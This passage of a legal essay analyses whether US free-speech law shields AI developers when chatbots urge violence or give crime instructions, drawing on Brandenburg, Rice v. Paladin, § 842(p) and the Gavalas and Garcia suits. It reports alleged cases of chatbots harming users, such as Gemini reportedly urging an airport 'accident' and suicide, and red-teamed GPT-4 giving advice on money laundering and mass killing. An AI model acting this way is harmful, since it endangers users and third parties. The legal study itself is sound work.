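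### Why most operational help is not incitement

Operational help usually tells a person how to do something without urging them to do it. On the day of the Florida State University shooting, the gunman asked ChatGPT when a campus building was busiest. An answer to that question would not encourage him to attack. A workable plan for blowing up a bridge is much more dangerous than a rant about why someone should do it, but only the rant resembles incitement.

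The First Amendment may still not protect the plan. Teaching can violate the material support statutes even if it doesn't urge anyone to act, and courts have judged instruction manuals for crime under rules other than incitement.

Some conversations combine operational help with urging. For example, a model might correct a fault in an attack plan and then tell the user that he is ready and should go tonight. But chatbots often praise whatever their users propose, so a court would have to decide whether the model was pushing the user towards violence or praising his plan as it would have praised any other.

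### The Gemini "missions"

The suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas comes close to the case of a model that does the urging. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google on 4 March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Jonathan, who lived in Jupiter, Florida, spoke to a voice version of Google's Gemini chatbot as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

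The suit alleges that Gemini sent him on "missions". In one, CBS News reported, it encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" at the airport to free his AI wife while avoiding federal agents. He went to the area in late September 2025 wearing tactical gear. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint says that after this mission failed, the chatbot urged him to take his own life, and he did. The complaint, as quoted by Tone, also says the missions were "tied to real companies, real coordinates, and real infrastructure".

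Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company added that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm.

In May 2026 Google asked the federal court in San Jose, California, to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint is framed around design but is really about what the chatbot said (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026)). In its last brief, filed in July, Google argued that nobody can base an injury claim on a "hazard" in words and ideas, or on editorial judgments about when Gemini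 should refuse to respond (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by 5 December.

News reports say that Gemini "incited" Gavalas, but the claims they list are for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. Incitement could become important if the judge decides that the outputs are speech, because the family might then argue that these outputs were incitement and therefore unprotected.

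That argument would have trouble with the word "lawless", because the injury in the suit is the suicide, and suicide is not generally a crime. The airport allegation fits the word, since causing a catastrophic accident there would be a crime, but nobody was hurt there. A California appeals court still applied the *Brandenburg* test to a suicide in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where parents blamed the music of Ozzy Osbourne, and it found no call to immediate action in the lyrics. Gemini's alleged messages differ from a song because they addressed one man and responded to what he said.

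### Who has the intent

Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that a chatbot's output loses its protection if it amounts to incitement. But *Brandenburg* requires intent, and when a model generates text urging violence, it is not obvious who could have had that intent.

On one view, a chatbot's message suggesting violence may not qualify as incitement, even if it reads exactly like incitement, because nobody incited the violence. The model is not a legal person, and the developer's staff didn't write the message or know that anyone had received it. The user may not have wanted violence until the chatbot suggested it.

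The objection is that a company could then avoid responsibility by using software to communicate. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility and was never just a description of someone's mental state. They point out that courts routinely infer intent or attribute it to someone else. For example, in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to a contract to sell his farm although he said he had signed it as a joke. Corporations can also commit crimes, even though they have no minds.

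These examples are weaker than they first seem. Contract law holds a signer to an agreement he secretly meant as a joke, because the buyer relied on his signature. Incitement law requires actual intent so that people aren't punished for speaking carelessly. Courts normally attribute a guilty mind to a corporation because one of its employees had one. The first answer therefore probably describes current law correctly, even if it leaves a dangerous model's words unpunished.

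A second answer is that the developer has the intent if it knew that its model tended to urge violence. Defamation law offers some support. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that if a company knows its model is spreading a particular falsehood about someone and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it, that failure could amount to "actual malice", the mental state that public figures must prove. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that received reports of its chatbot sending users on violent missions and changed nothing.

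But actual malice includes recklessness about the truth, and recklessness isn't enough for incitement. Tone makes a similar point about aiding and abetting: repeated warnings may show that a developer could foresee harm, but not that it intended harm. The Gavalas complaint has the same weakness. CBS News quotes its allegation that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to maximize engagement through emotional dependency. If that is true, it shows that Google wanted Gavalas to keep talking, but not that it wanted an accident at an airport.

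A plaintiff might try to prove knowledge with statistics. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model urges violence in one conversation in ten million, and that users hold 100 million conversations a day. The developer can then be practically certain that its model will urge about ten people to violence each day, but not that any of them will act, let alone immediately. In the cases about ISIS's use of Twitter and the sale of guns to Mexican cartels, the Supreme Court also refused to treat general knowledge of misuse as participation in a particular crime. The plaintiff would have a much stronger case if a reviewer had watched the model press one user to attack that night, understood that the user was about to do it, and let the conversation continue.

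### An objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI programs to agents who act for other people and create risks but have no intentions. They propose that the law presume such a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would instead test whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

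Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright. For incitement, a court might first ask whether a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's words as a call for immediate violence. If so, the developer would be liable unless it had taken reasonable precautions, such as testing how the model behaves in long role-plays with deluded users.

This conflicts with *Counterman*, which rejected a purely objective test even for threats. Ayres and Balkin reply that the Court's reasons don't apply here, because a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They are right about the program, but the developer would pay the damages, and fear of that can lead it to censor the program. Tone notes that a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, whereas a developer can't review every output and would have to use broad restrictions, perhaps blocking whole subjects.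 A model trained under that threat might refuse to write a rebel's speech for a novelist, or to discuss with a student whether John Brown was right to raid Harpers Ferry.

Users have an interest in those conversations too. Ayres and Balkin respond that listeners' interests don't normally change the standard, since courts don't excuse someone who defames a public figure with actual malice just because readers want to read it. But the speaker in that example has a guilty mind, which is missing when a model produces the speech.

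The presumption about foreseeable consequences would also need a limit. A developer can foresee that someone will misuse a frank answer about chemistry, so a court that treated every foreseeable result as intended would treat ordinary information as incitement. The proposal works better if it applies only to words that urge violence. Even then, its second step is a negligence rule, and whether the First Amendment allows that depends partly on whether a model's output is speech. The proposal is a reasonable suggestion for changing the law, but a trial judge who follows *Counterman* can't adopt it for incitement.

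### Imminence over weeks of conversation

*Brandenburg* and *Claiborne Hardware* concerned speeches to crowds, and Hess made a single remark in the street. Gavalas's dangerous exchanges with Gemini allegedly lasted two months. A court could treat such a conversation as one long act of persuasion, in which case the early messages came too long before any violence to count as incitement. It could instead look at the last messages before the user acted, which fits the cases better. If a chatbot spends eight weeks convincing a man that he is a soldier and then tells him to attack within the hour, the final instruction concerns imminent action, and the earlier weeks are evidence that he was likely to obey.

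The prosecution of Michelle Carter, a Massachusetts teenager, depended on a similar distinction. She had encouraged her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. When he abandoned an attempt in 2014, she told him by phone to go back. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because of that instruction, not the earlier texts. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free speech defence, treating her words as part of a crime that required only recklessness. But Carter knew her boyfriend's condition and what he was doing at that moment, while no person at the developer knows either of these things in the urging-model case.

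There is also an argument for relaxing the imminence requirement in private conversations. In a 1927 opinion, Justice Brandeis wrote that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, if there is time for it. Others could answer Evers when he spoke to a crowd, but nobody else sees a chatbot's messages to a user. The ABA Journal reports an allegation that Gemini told Gavalas his father was a "foreign intelligence asset", which would have made Gavalas less likely to listen to the person best placed to help him. However, someone who talks to a chatbot for two months usually also meets other people, reads the news and has time to reconsider. The developer also has time to notice the danger, but that supports a negligence claim better than an incitement claim.

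A prosecutor can avoid the imminence requirement by charging solicitation, the crime of asking or encouraging someone to commit a specific offence. A man who asks a friend in January to commit a murder in June is guilty of solicitation. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court repeated that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. An order to attack a named warehouse on a named date would be specific enough. Solicitation still requires intent, so the charge would not help a prosecutor convict a developer who wanted no attack.

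In the case where the model urges violence, a claim against the developer that depends on incitement should fail for lack of intent, even if the chatbot told the user to act immediately and he obeyed. The result could be different for an extremist who retrains a model to talk sympathizers into violence and directs it at people who are ready to act that day. He would have the required intent and would be using the model to deliver his message. But if he were content for them to attack whenever they felt prepared, *Hess* might still protect him from an incitement charge.

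## Instructions for crime and the limits of free speech

Instructions for a crime rarely urge anyone to commit it, and they remain usable long after publication, so almost none would count as incitement under *Brandenburg*. If that test applied to them, the First Amendment would protect nearly every bomb manual.

In a report to Congress on bomb-making information, the Department of Justice (1997) concluded that the imminence test for advocacy mostly doesn't apply to instructions for crime. It gave the example of someone who teaches a taxpayer in October how to cheat on a return due in April. The crime is months away, but the teacher can still be guilty of aiding it. The department reasoned that courts require imminence for advocacy because advocacy is often political and its effects are hard to predict. Neither reason applies to an accomplice who gives a bank robber the combination to the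 safe.

Much of the law on instructions for crime depends on whether a defendant is more like an accomplice who knows what a robber plans to do or someone who writes a chemistry textbook and knows nothing about her readers.

### The *Hit Man* case

In 1983 Paladin Enterprises, a mail-order publisher, released *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, with 130 pages of instructions for contract killing. James Perry of Detroit ordered a copy in January 1992, along with a guide to making silencers. On 3 March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired him to get the roughly $2 million settlement Trevor had received for his injuries. Perry followed the book closely, from finding a client to making the scene look like a burglary.

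The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin asked the judge to rule for it without a trial, arguing that the First Amendment was a complete defence. For that motion only, it conceded that it had marketed the book to attract criminals, that it intended and knew that criminals would use it to commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also meant to sell to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasize about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plans. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, holding that the book taught murder but didn't incite it.

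The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Judge Luttig reasoned that helping a criminal with words still counts as help. Courts had already upheld the convictions of speakers who taught audiences to file false tax returns, and in 1990 another appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who distributed a computer program that helped users record and analyse bets. Luttig read *Brandenburg* as protecting only "mere abstract teaching" that violence is right or necessary, which does not include instructions for killing somebody.

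Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might require stronger proof of intent than an ordinary civil claim. Publishers who address a large and mixed audience can always foresee that some reader will misuse what they print, and the First Amendment may sometimes protect them even if they foresaw the misuse or knew of it. But it doesn't protect a publisher whose purpose is to assist murderers, no matter how many other people buy the book.

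The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the publisher's insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) reports that the case settled for an undisclosed sum in the millions. No jury decided whether Paladin had wanted to help murderers.

### The ruling without the concession

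Paladin conceded intent, which an AI developer is unlikely to do. But Luttig wrote that a jury could have found the necessary intent without that concession, from four kinds of evidence taken together. The book's stated purpose was to teach murder. Its text encouraged readers to kill. Paladin sold it through a catalogue, and a jury could read the catalogue's description as an appeal to criminals. A jury could also find that the book had no real use except to help murderers.

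There is little of this evidence against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who advertises it for homework, office work and programming. Nearly all of its users want lawful help. A model's output might encourage a particular user to kill, as *Hit Man* did. But Paladin chose to print and sell that encouragement, whereas no employee of the developer chose the model's words. The ruling would be a much greater threat to sellers who seek out criminals, as WormGPT's did.

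So the rule in *Rice* holds without the concession, but it applies to few defendants. Luttig expected this and wrote that "only the rarest case" would include evidence of intent from outside the publication. He excluded news reports, and he thought that makers of films that viewers imitate would almost never be liable. He also declined to decide about instructions for activities that are lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances, though he thought such claims would rarely get past a judge. Most of what people ask a chatbot about chemistry, locks or firearms concerns activities of this kind.

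The ruling binds only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley note in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that scholars have heavily criticized the ruling's reasoning and that most courts have refused to impose liability in less extreme cases.

### Publishers who won

*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old boy who died after apparently trying a dangerous sexual practice he had read about in *Hustler*. The article described the practice in detail but told readers not to attempt it. A jury awarded damages on the theory that the article had incited him, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because it found no advocacy in the article, let alone incitement.

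*Hustler* and Paladin both published details that a reader could follow, and both could foresee that somebody would. The main difference is that Paladin had conceded it wanted some readers to act. The families in *Rice* also relied on aiding and abetting, which wasn't available in *Herceg* because the boy had harmed only himself. *Herceg* therefore offers developers less protection than it first appears to, at least when a user attacks someone else.

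Other publishers have won cases over simple mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not liable to readers who relied on an encyclopedia that wrongly depicted a deadly mushroom as edible. Tone recounts that the judges worried nobody would dare write about cutting down trees or keeping bees if an injured reader could sue. In 1997, the Department of Justice said that courts had uniformly refused to hold publishers liable just because misuse was foreseeable.

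### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions on the internet for building a similar bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information for criminal use, but Congress first asked for a study, which became the 1997 report.

The Department of Justice found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress substantially devoted to making bombs and similar weapons, and more than 110 bomb-making texts listed on a single website. Investigators had found that people connected with several plots, including the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had such manuals. The department concluded that Congress could not ban the information outright. Encyclopedias and government manuals contained similar material, so banning other publications would achieve too little to justify restricting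 speech. But Congress could punish people who distributed the information to help criminals, or who gave it to a particular person knowing that he intended to commit a crime.

Congress adopted most of this proposal in 1999 as 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). The law covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so.

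| | Intent branch | Knowledge branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Anyone, including unknown readers | A particular person |
| Mental state | The defendant intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence | The defendant knows that this person intends to use it for such a crime |
| Example | An extremist posts bomb instructions, hoping that a reader will attack | A bookseller supplies a manual to a customer who has said whom he will bomb |

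The law applies to companies as well as individuals. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and an organization can be fined up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Neither branch of the law requires an attack to follow. But its definitions don't cover ordinary pistols and rifles, so it wouldn't apply to advice about a shooting like the one at Florida State University.

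The department thought that, under the intent branch, the Constitution required an actual purpose to help bring about a crime. A prosecutor can't infer that purpose from foreseeable misuse alone. In 2002 a website operator named Austin pleaded guilty under this branch after posting bomb-making information online. Because of the plea, the case did little to show how much evidence of purpose a court would demand.

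The knowledge branch needed more careful drafting. Knowing that something will happen usually means being practically certain of it, and nobody can be that certain that a would-be bomber will carry out his plan. The department therefore recommended asking what the defendant knew about the recipient's present intention. It should then be enough that the defendant was aware of a "high probability" that the recipient intended a crime, and a clear statement of intent from the recipient should normally establish that awareness.

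The department was less confident that this branch was constitutional. It quoted the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who thought that requiring people to keep quiet when they have no wish to help a crime would seriously burden speech. But a seller who has heard a customer's criminal plan has to refuse only that customer and can keep selling the book to everyone else. The rule therefore burdens speech much less than liability for any foreseeable misuse, which a publisher can avoid only by not publishing.

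The department also proposed a broader version that would have covered anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient would commit a crime, but Congress didn't adopt it. Under that version, a prosecutor could have argued that the text of a conversation gave the developer reasonable cause, even if nobody had read the conversation.

### A chatbot that knows what the user wants

Suppose a user tells a hosted chatbot that he intends to bomb a clinic, and the model explains how to build the bomb. A person who gave that explanation would probably be guilty under the knowledge branch, even if she didn't want the bombing to happen. The user's statement would show that she knew his plan, unless she had good reason to think he was joking. Under the intent branch, a prosecutor would have to show that she wanted someone to use her explanation for such a crime.

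The developer is harder to convict. The intent branch fails if nobody at the company wanted an attack, and the knowledge branch probably fails too if no employee has read what the user said. If the user is a stranger who never reveals a purpose, even a person in the chatbot's place would lack the necessary knowledge.

But if a reviewer reads the conversation, believes the user and leaves the account open while the model goes on explaining, the company is knowingly supplying information to a particular person who wants it for a bombing. The knowledge branch is a greater danger to developers here than the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, because *Rosemond* left unclear whether that law covers merchants who know about a crime but don't care whether it happens. Under the knowledge branch, not caring is no defence, and the developer can be guilty even if the police arrest the user before he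 builds anything.

The developer could still argue that the reviewer wasn't sure. People describe bombings in thrillers, jokes and angry rants, and a reviewer may see a few sentences with little context. Her notes would be important evidence. The case against the developer would be weak if she wrote that the user was probably a novelist, but if her notes said that he had named a target and a date and seemed serious, the developer would have trouble explaining why it kept serving him.

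In the flagged-account case, closing the account ends the supply of information, and § 842(p) doesn't require the developer to call the police.

### Speech integral to criminal conduct

Courts often justify such laws under the First Amendment by citing an exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. The exception comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to force it into an illegal business arrangement. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech used as an integral part of a crime. The Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 but then cited it repeatedly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*.

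In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld a law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse material. It held that the First Amendment does not protect offers to take part in illegal transactions, though it does protect abstract arguments for breaking the law. Such an offer proposes a particular illegal deal, so it is closer to operational help than to a textbook.

*United States v. Hansen* (2023) is more relevant to chatbots because it concerned helping people break the law as well as asking them to. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging people to enter or stay in the country illegally. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only the purposeful solicitation or facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knows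 are illegal.

A law read this way wouldn't cover a developer that doesn't want its users to commit crimes. But the Court was interpreting one immigration statute. The knowledge branch of § 842(p) punishes a person who knowingly helps a criminal without sharing his purpose, and the Court didn't decide whether Congress may do that.

The exception would leave very little speech protected if a legislature could invoke it by calling the speech a crime. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh argues that the exception applies only if the speech helps cause or threatens other illegal conduct. In an essay on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the law professor Ronald Krotoszynski objects to letting prosecutors escape the First Amendment by charging solicitation instead of incitement. He wants courts to ask, for every crime committed through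 speech, whether the words caused serious harm or obviously could have. A bombing plan written for a user who has named his target would satisfy both scholars' tests, while a general answer about explosives might satisfy neither.

### Volokh on crime-facilitating speech

The exception works best when the speaker and the criminal are dealing with each other, and is harder to apply to information offered to everybody. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Volokh defines the term as speech that makes it easier for people to commit crimes, torts or other harms. His examples include bomb manuals, realistic crime novels, reports of security flaws in software, newspaper stories that name a witness and advice on avoiding a tax audit. He calls most of this material dual-use because it also helps law-abiding people. For example, hackers can use a report of a security flaw to break in, but the software's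 owner can use it to repair the flaw.

A court might try to separate these cases by asking, as the court did in *Rice*, whether the speaker wanted to help criminals. Volokh warns that purpose is hard to prove and dangerous to let juries guess at. Two people could publish identical instructions, one to warn the public and one to help bombers, and readers would get the same help from either. The Department of Justice acknowledged this difficulty in 1997 but still thought the government could punish a publisher if it proved a bad purpose. The objection has some force for books but matters less for a developer, because without a purpose requirement the company could be liable for every answer that somebody misused.

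Volokh also considers narrower lines that don't depend on the speaker's purpose. He says two kinds of speech have virtually no value: speech to particular people the speaker knows are criminals, and facts with very few lawful uses. He separately considers speech that could facilitate extraordinarily severe harms.

For AI, the first of these lines closely resembles the knowledge branch of § 842(p), and has the same gap when no employee has read the conversation. The second would cover little of what general-purpose models produce, since most technical facts have many lawful uses. The line for extraordinarily severe harms could matter more, since it might justify restricting help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even when the person asking is probably a student. But it would have to be narrow, because much ordinary biology and chemistry is of some use to someone who wants to make a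 weapon.

Volokh observed in 2004 that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided whether to recognize a general exception for crime-facilitating speech. *Williams* and *Hansen* didn't decide it either, because neither concerned someone who offered useful information to the public.

### Applying the rules to red-teaming results

Before releasing a model, developers usually pay people to try to make it produce harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of GPT-4 readily gave advice on laundering money and on killing as many people as possible with only a dollar. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley ask which such outputs would create legal liability if they reached a real user.

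One of the paper's examples is a request to "write me a technical manual on how to become a hitman". A user follows the answer and kills someone. The facts resemble *Rice*, but the paper concludes that the developer would probably escape liability, because it is nearly impossible to prove the necessary mental state when a system answers so many people. It reaches similar conclusions about financial crime and immigration. People who knowingly helped others prepare false tax returns have gone to prison, but a model's advice on laundering money doesn't show that its maker wanted to help. An immigrant might overstay a visa because of a chatbot's mistake, as Hansen's victims did because of his lies, but OpenAI probably wouldn't be liable unless it had set out to mislead people. Some other outputs that testers look for, such as hate speech, may not be illegal at all.

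They see more risk in training. Developers pay annotators to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Suppose a company tells its annotators to reward helpfulness and says nothing about criminal requests, and an annotator who is also an employee knowingly gives high ratings to good advice on committing crimes. The company's own agent has then improved the model for that use, which could be the basis for a claim. They expect such a management failure to be rare and hard to prove.

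Even this claim looks weaker since *Smith & Wesson*, because the annotator knows that the model may help criminals, but not which criminals or crimes. But if the company told annotators to reward answers that help criminals, those instructions would be direct evidence of what it wanted.

The paper argues that liability is more plausible for outsiders who deliberately retrain a model to cause harm. Someone who trains a model to teach bomb-making and releases it hoping that users will attack people could violate the intent branch of § 842(p), even without meeting those users.

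### How a model differs from a manual

Paladin sold about 13,000 copies of *Hit Man*, all with the same text, and could keep the book from unknown murderers only by withholding it from everyone. This usual publisher's objection to liability is weaker for a chatbot developer, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. The developer can refuse one request and answer the next, much as the Department of Justice imagined a bookseller turning away a single customer. It can also change which questions the chatbot answers later. When McHugh asked ChatGPT in April 2026 how a hired killer might avoid detection, it gave practical answers, but in July it refused every version of the question. Paladin could only stop selling its book, and notes in the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech* mention about eight copies online.

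A model that readily treats requests as suspicious will also refuse innocent people, such as novelists and chemistry students. But it can still answer their other questions, so the loss is smaller than if a court kept a whole book off the market.

A manual also can't respond to what its reader wants. McHugh calls *Hit Man* an "inert object" because it couldn't adapt to Perry. If Perry had told a chatbot that he was going to kill a family for money, its answer would have had an obvious criminal use, even if the same facts had lawful uses for other people. His statement would also be a record of his intentions, but weaker evidence against the developer, for the same reason that an unread statement doesn't satisfy the knowledge branch. And users who expect a refusal can lie about their purpose or not mention it.

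The third difference is that a model can fill gaps on request. Luttig wrote that *Hit Man* was so detailed that it was as if the instructor were "literally present" with the killer. But a reader who got stuck could only reread the page. A chatbot's user can describe what went wrong, ask for a substitute for a part he can't find, and come back if the new version fails. This help is much closer than a book to the "training" and "expert advice" that the material support statutes cover.

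Gap-filling also weakens the argument that the information was already public. The Department of Justice argued that Congress couldn't ban bomb manuals because anyone could find similar ones in a library, but no library has a correction to one man's faulty device. The department also thought that someone who gave robbers a bank's blueprint in order to help them would be an accomplice, even if he had copied it from a textbook.

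These differences make the First Amendment a weaker defence for a developer than it was for *Hustler*, particularly when a model helps a user who has said he plans to kill. A prosecutor using § 842(p), or a family relying on *Rice*, would still have to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended.

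## Whose speech a model's answer is

Nobody in the *Hit Man* case doubted that the book was Paladin's speech, so the court only had to decide whether the First Amendment protected it. A chatbot's answer has no obvious author, and two of a developer's defences depend on who the author is. The First Amendment defence is strongest if the answer is the speech of someone with free speech rights, such as the developer or the user. Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content, covers the developer only if someone other than the developer supplied the answer.

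If a developer's staff knowingly let a model help an attacker, the First Amendment probably wouldn't protect the company, no matter whose speech the model's answers are. Authorship matters more when nobody at the company knew and the victims sue for negligence or a defective product.

### The developer as speaker

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment probably protects most of what language models write. Henderson summarizes their two main reasons in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023): developers may have a right to speak through their models, and users have a right to hear the result. FIRE (2025) develops the first reason in a court brief, arguing that developers make expressive decisions when they choose how to train a model and which answers to reinforce, and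 that the model's output conveys those decisions to the reader. Users add their own expression through their prompts.

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that developers aren't trying to say anything in particular. A video game designer can tell a personal story in software, but chatbot developers want a model that can express almost any idea, including ideas they have never considered or would reject. They also can't predict what it will write in reply to a new prompt. Salib compares them to parents, who aren't speaking when their children speak. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because people ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. The model has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. On this view, an answer has no speaker whom the First Amendment protects.

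Salib probably understates how much developers steer their models. A company that trains its chatbot not to take sides on abortion has made an editorial choice, much as a newspaper might. But that choice is a better reason to protect the company's general policy than to protect each sentence the model writes, and it is an especially weak reason to protect operational help. If a developer trains its model to refuse to plan attacks and the model plans one anyway, the developer can hardly call the plan its own message.

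### Words without a human author

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue more broadly in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's output is not speech, because speech requires an intention to communicate and models lack one. On this view, users have at best a weak right to receive the output. They allow that an output might be speech when the developer directs the model to produce that particular output, but they don't think a minor filter is enough.

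In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) argues that courts have never required a human author. Courts do ask about an intended message when someone burns a flag or wears an armband, because they need to decide whether wordless conduct counts as speech. Lyons says it would be strange to protect an armband but not a sentence. Lyons also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though players help determine what happens on screen.

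These precedents don't quite settle the matter. People wrote the dialogue and rules of the games in *Brown*, and an anonymous pamphlet has an author even if nobody knows who it is. Atkinson and colleagues say that no binding American precedent protects something made without significant, intentional human involvement. Decisions by some appeals courts that computer code is speech don't settle the matter either. Those courts protected code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and they let the government regulate what code does under a less demanding test.

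### The user's right to an answer

The argument from users' rights doesn't require identifying an author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The American recipients had First Amendment rights to assert even though the foreign senders had none. *Lamont* therefore casts doubt on the claim that nobody can have a right to receive words from a source without rights. Atkinson and colleagues could respond that the foreign pamphleteers, unlike a chatbot, meant something by their words. But when a tenant asks a chatbot about her lease, her interest in getting accurate information doesn't depend on whether the chatbot meant anything.

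Salib accepts that users have this interest and that they also use models as tools for producing their own speech. He thinks these interests call for weaker protection than speech itself. Courts often apply intermediate scrutiny in such cases, under which a law must serve an important government interest through methods substantially related to that interest. Laws that restrict protected speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, which few survive.

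If outputs were fully protected speech, a rule against models explaining how to build bombs might count as a prior restraint, a ban that applies before anyone has spoken, which courts rarely allow. Salib fears that lawmakers would then have to narrow safety rules so much that the rules would prevent little harm. FIRE fears that if outputs aren't speech, the government could decide what models tell people about any subject. Barthold (2026) shares FIRE's concern in *AI and the First Amendment*.

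Protecting a model's answers because of the user's interest in them addresses much of the concern about both dangerous answers and censorship. A court could allow a narrow rule about bombing plans because preventing bombings is an important government interest. It could still strike down a law against chatbots that criticize the governor, since protecting a governor from criticism is not such an interest.

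The right to receive speech would help an attacker little, because it doesn't cover instructions that a human teacher couldn't lawfully give him. The developer would have to rely on the interests of its other users, who lose useful answers if fear of lawsuits leads it to make the model more cautious. That argument is strongest in the stranger case, where each question looked ordinary and many innocent people ask similar ones.

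### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first American judge to face the question postponed deciding whose speech a model's answer is. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had allegedly fallen in love with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character and taken its replies as encouragement to die. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the judge described their argument as resting on users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

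On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, agreed that the companies could assert their users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared Character.AI to video games and other protected media. She replied, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, that her decision would depend on how the chatbot resembled those media, not on whether it did.

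Conway left open whether language models are speech, although Courthouse News reported that she had found they are not. Her order meant only that the free speech defence couldn't end the case before the two sides had gathered evidence. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas and expressions in it. Goldman doubts that anyone can separate the two, because describing what is wrong with the app requires describing what it says.

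In a footnote, she wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Garcia's lawyers had relied on *Miles v. City Council* (1983), in which an appeals court said the same about Blackie, a cat that supposedly talked. Character.AI's lawyers called the comparison "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Goldman calls the footnote a "strawman" because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself.

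Conway also complained that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman responds that words strung together are speech by definition, and that she should have asked whose speech they were. His criticism is fair, but the companies had made that question harder to answer by relying on listeners' rights without naming a speaker.

The judge let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's alleged wrongs. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google sold its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character.AI's needs. She inferred that Google knew of the danger because its employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Google might have answered with evidence of what it did about those warnings. Still, on this reasoning, a developer that customizes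 a model for one business client is more exposed to aiding-and-abetting claims than one that sells the same chatbot to everyone.

FIRE had urged Conway to let an appeals court review the order immediately, but the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court ruled on the question. No later ruling appears to have settled whether a model's output is speech. The question is before the judge in the Gavalas family's suit against Google, and Law360 reports that the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting also disputes the speech defence.

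### What Section 230 protects

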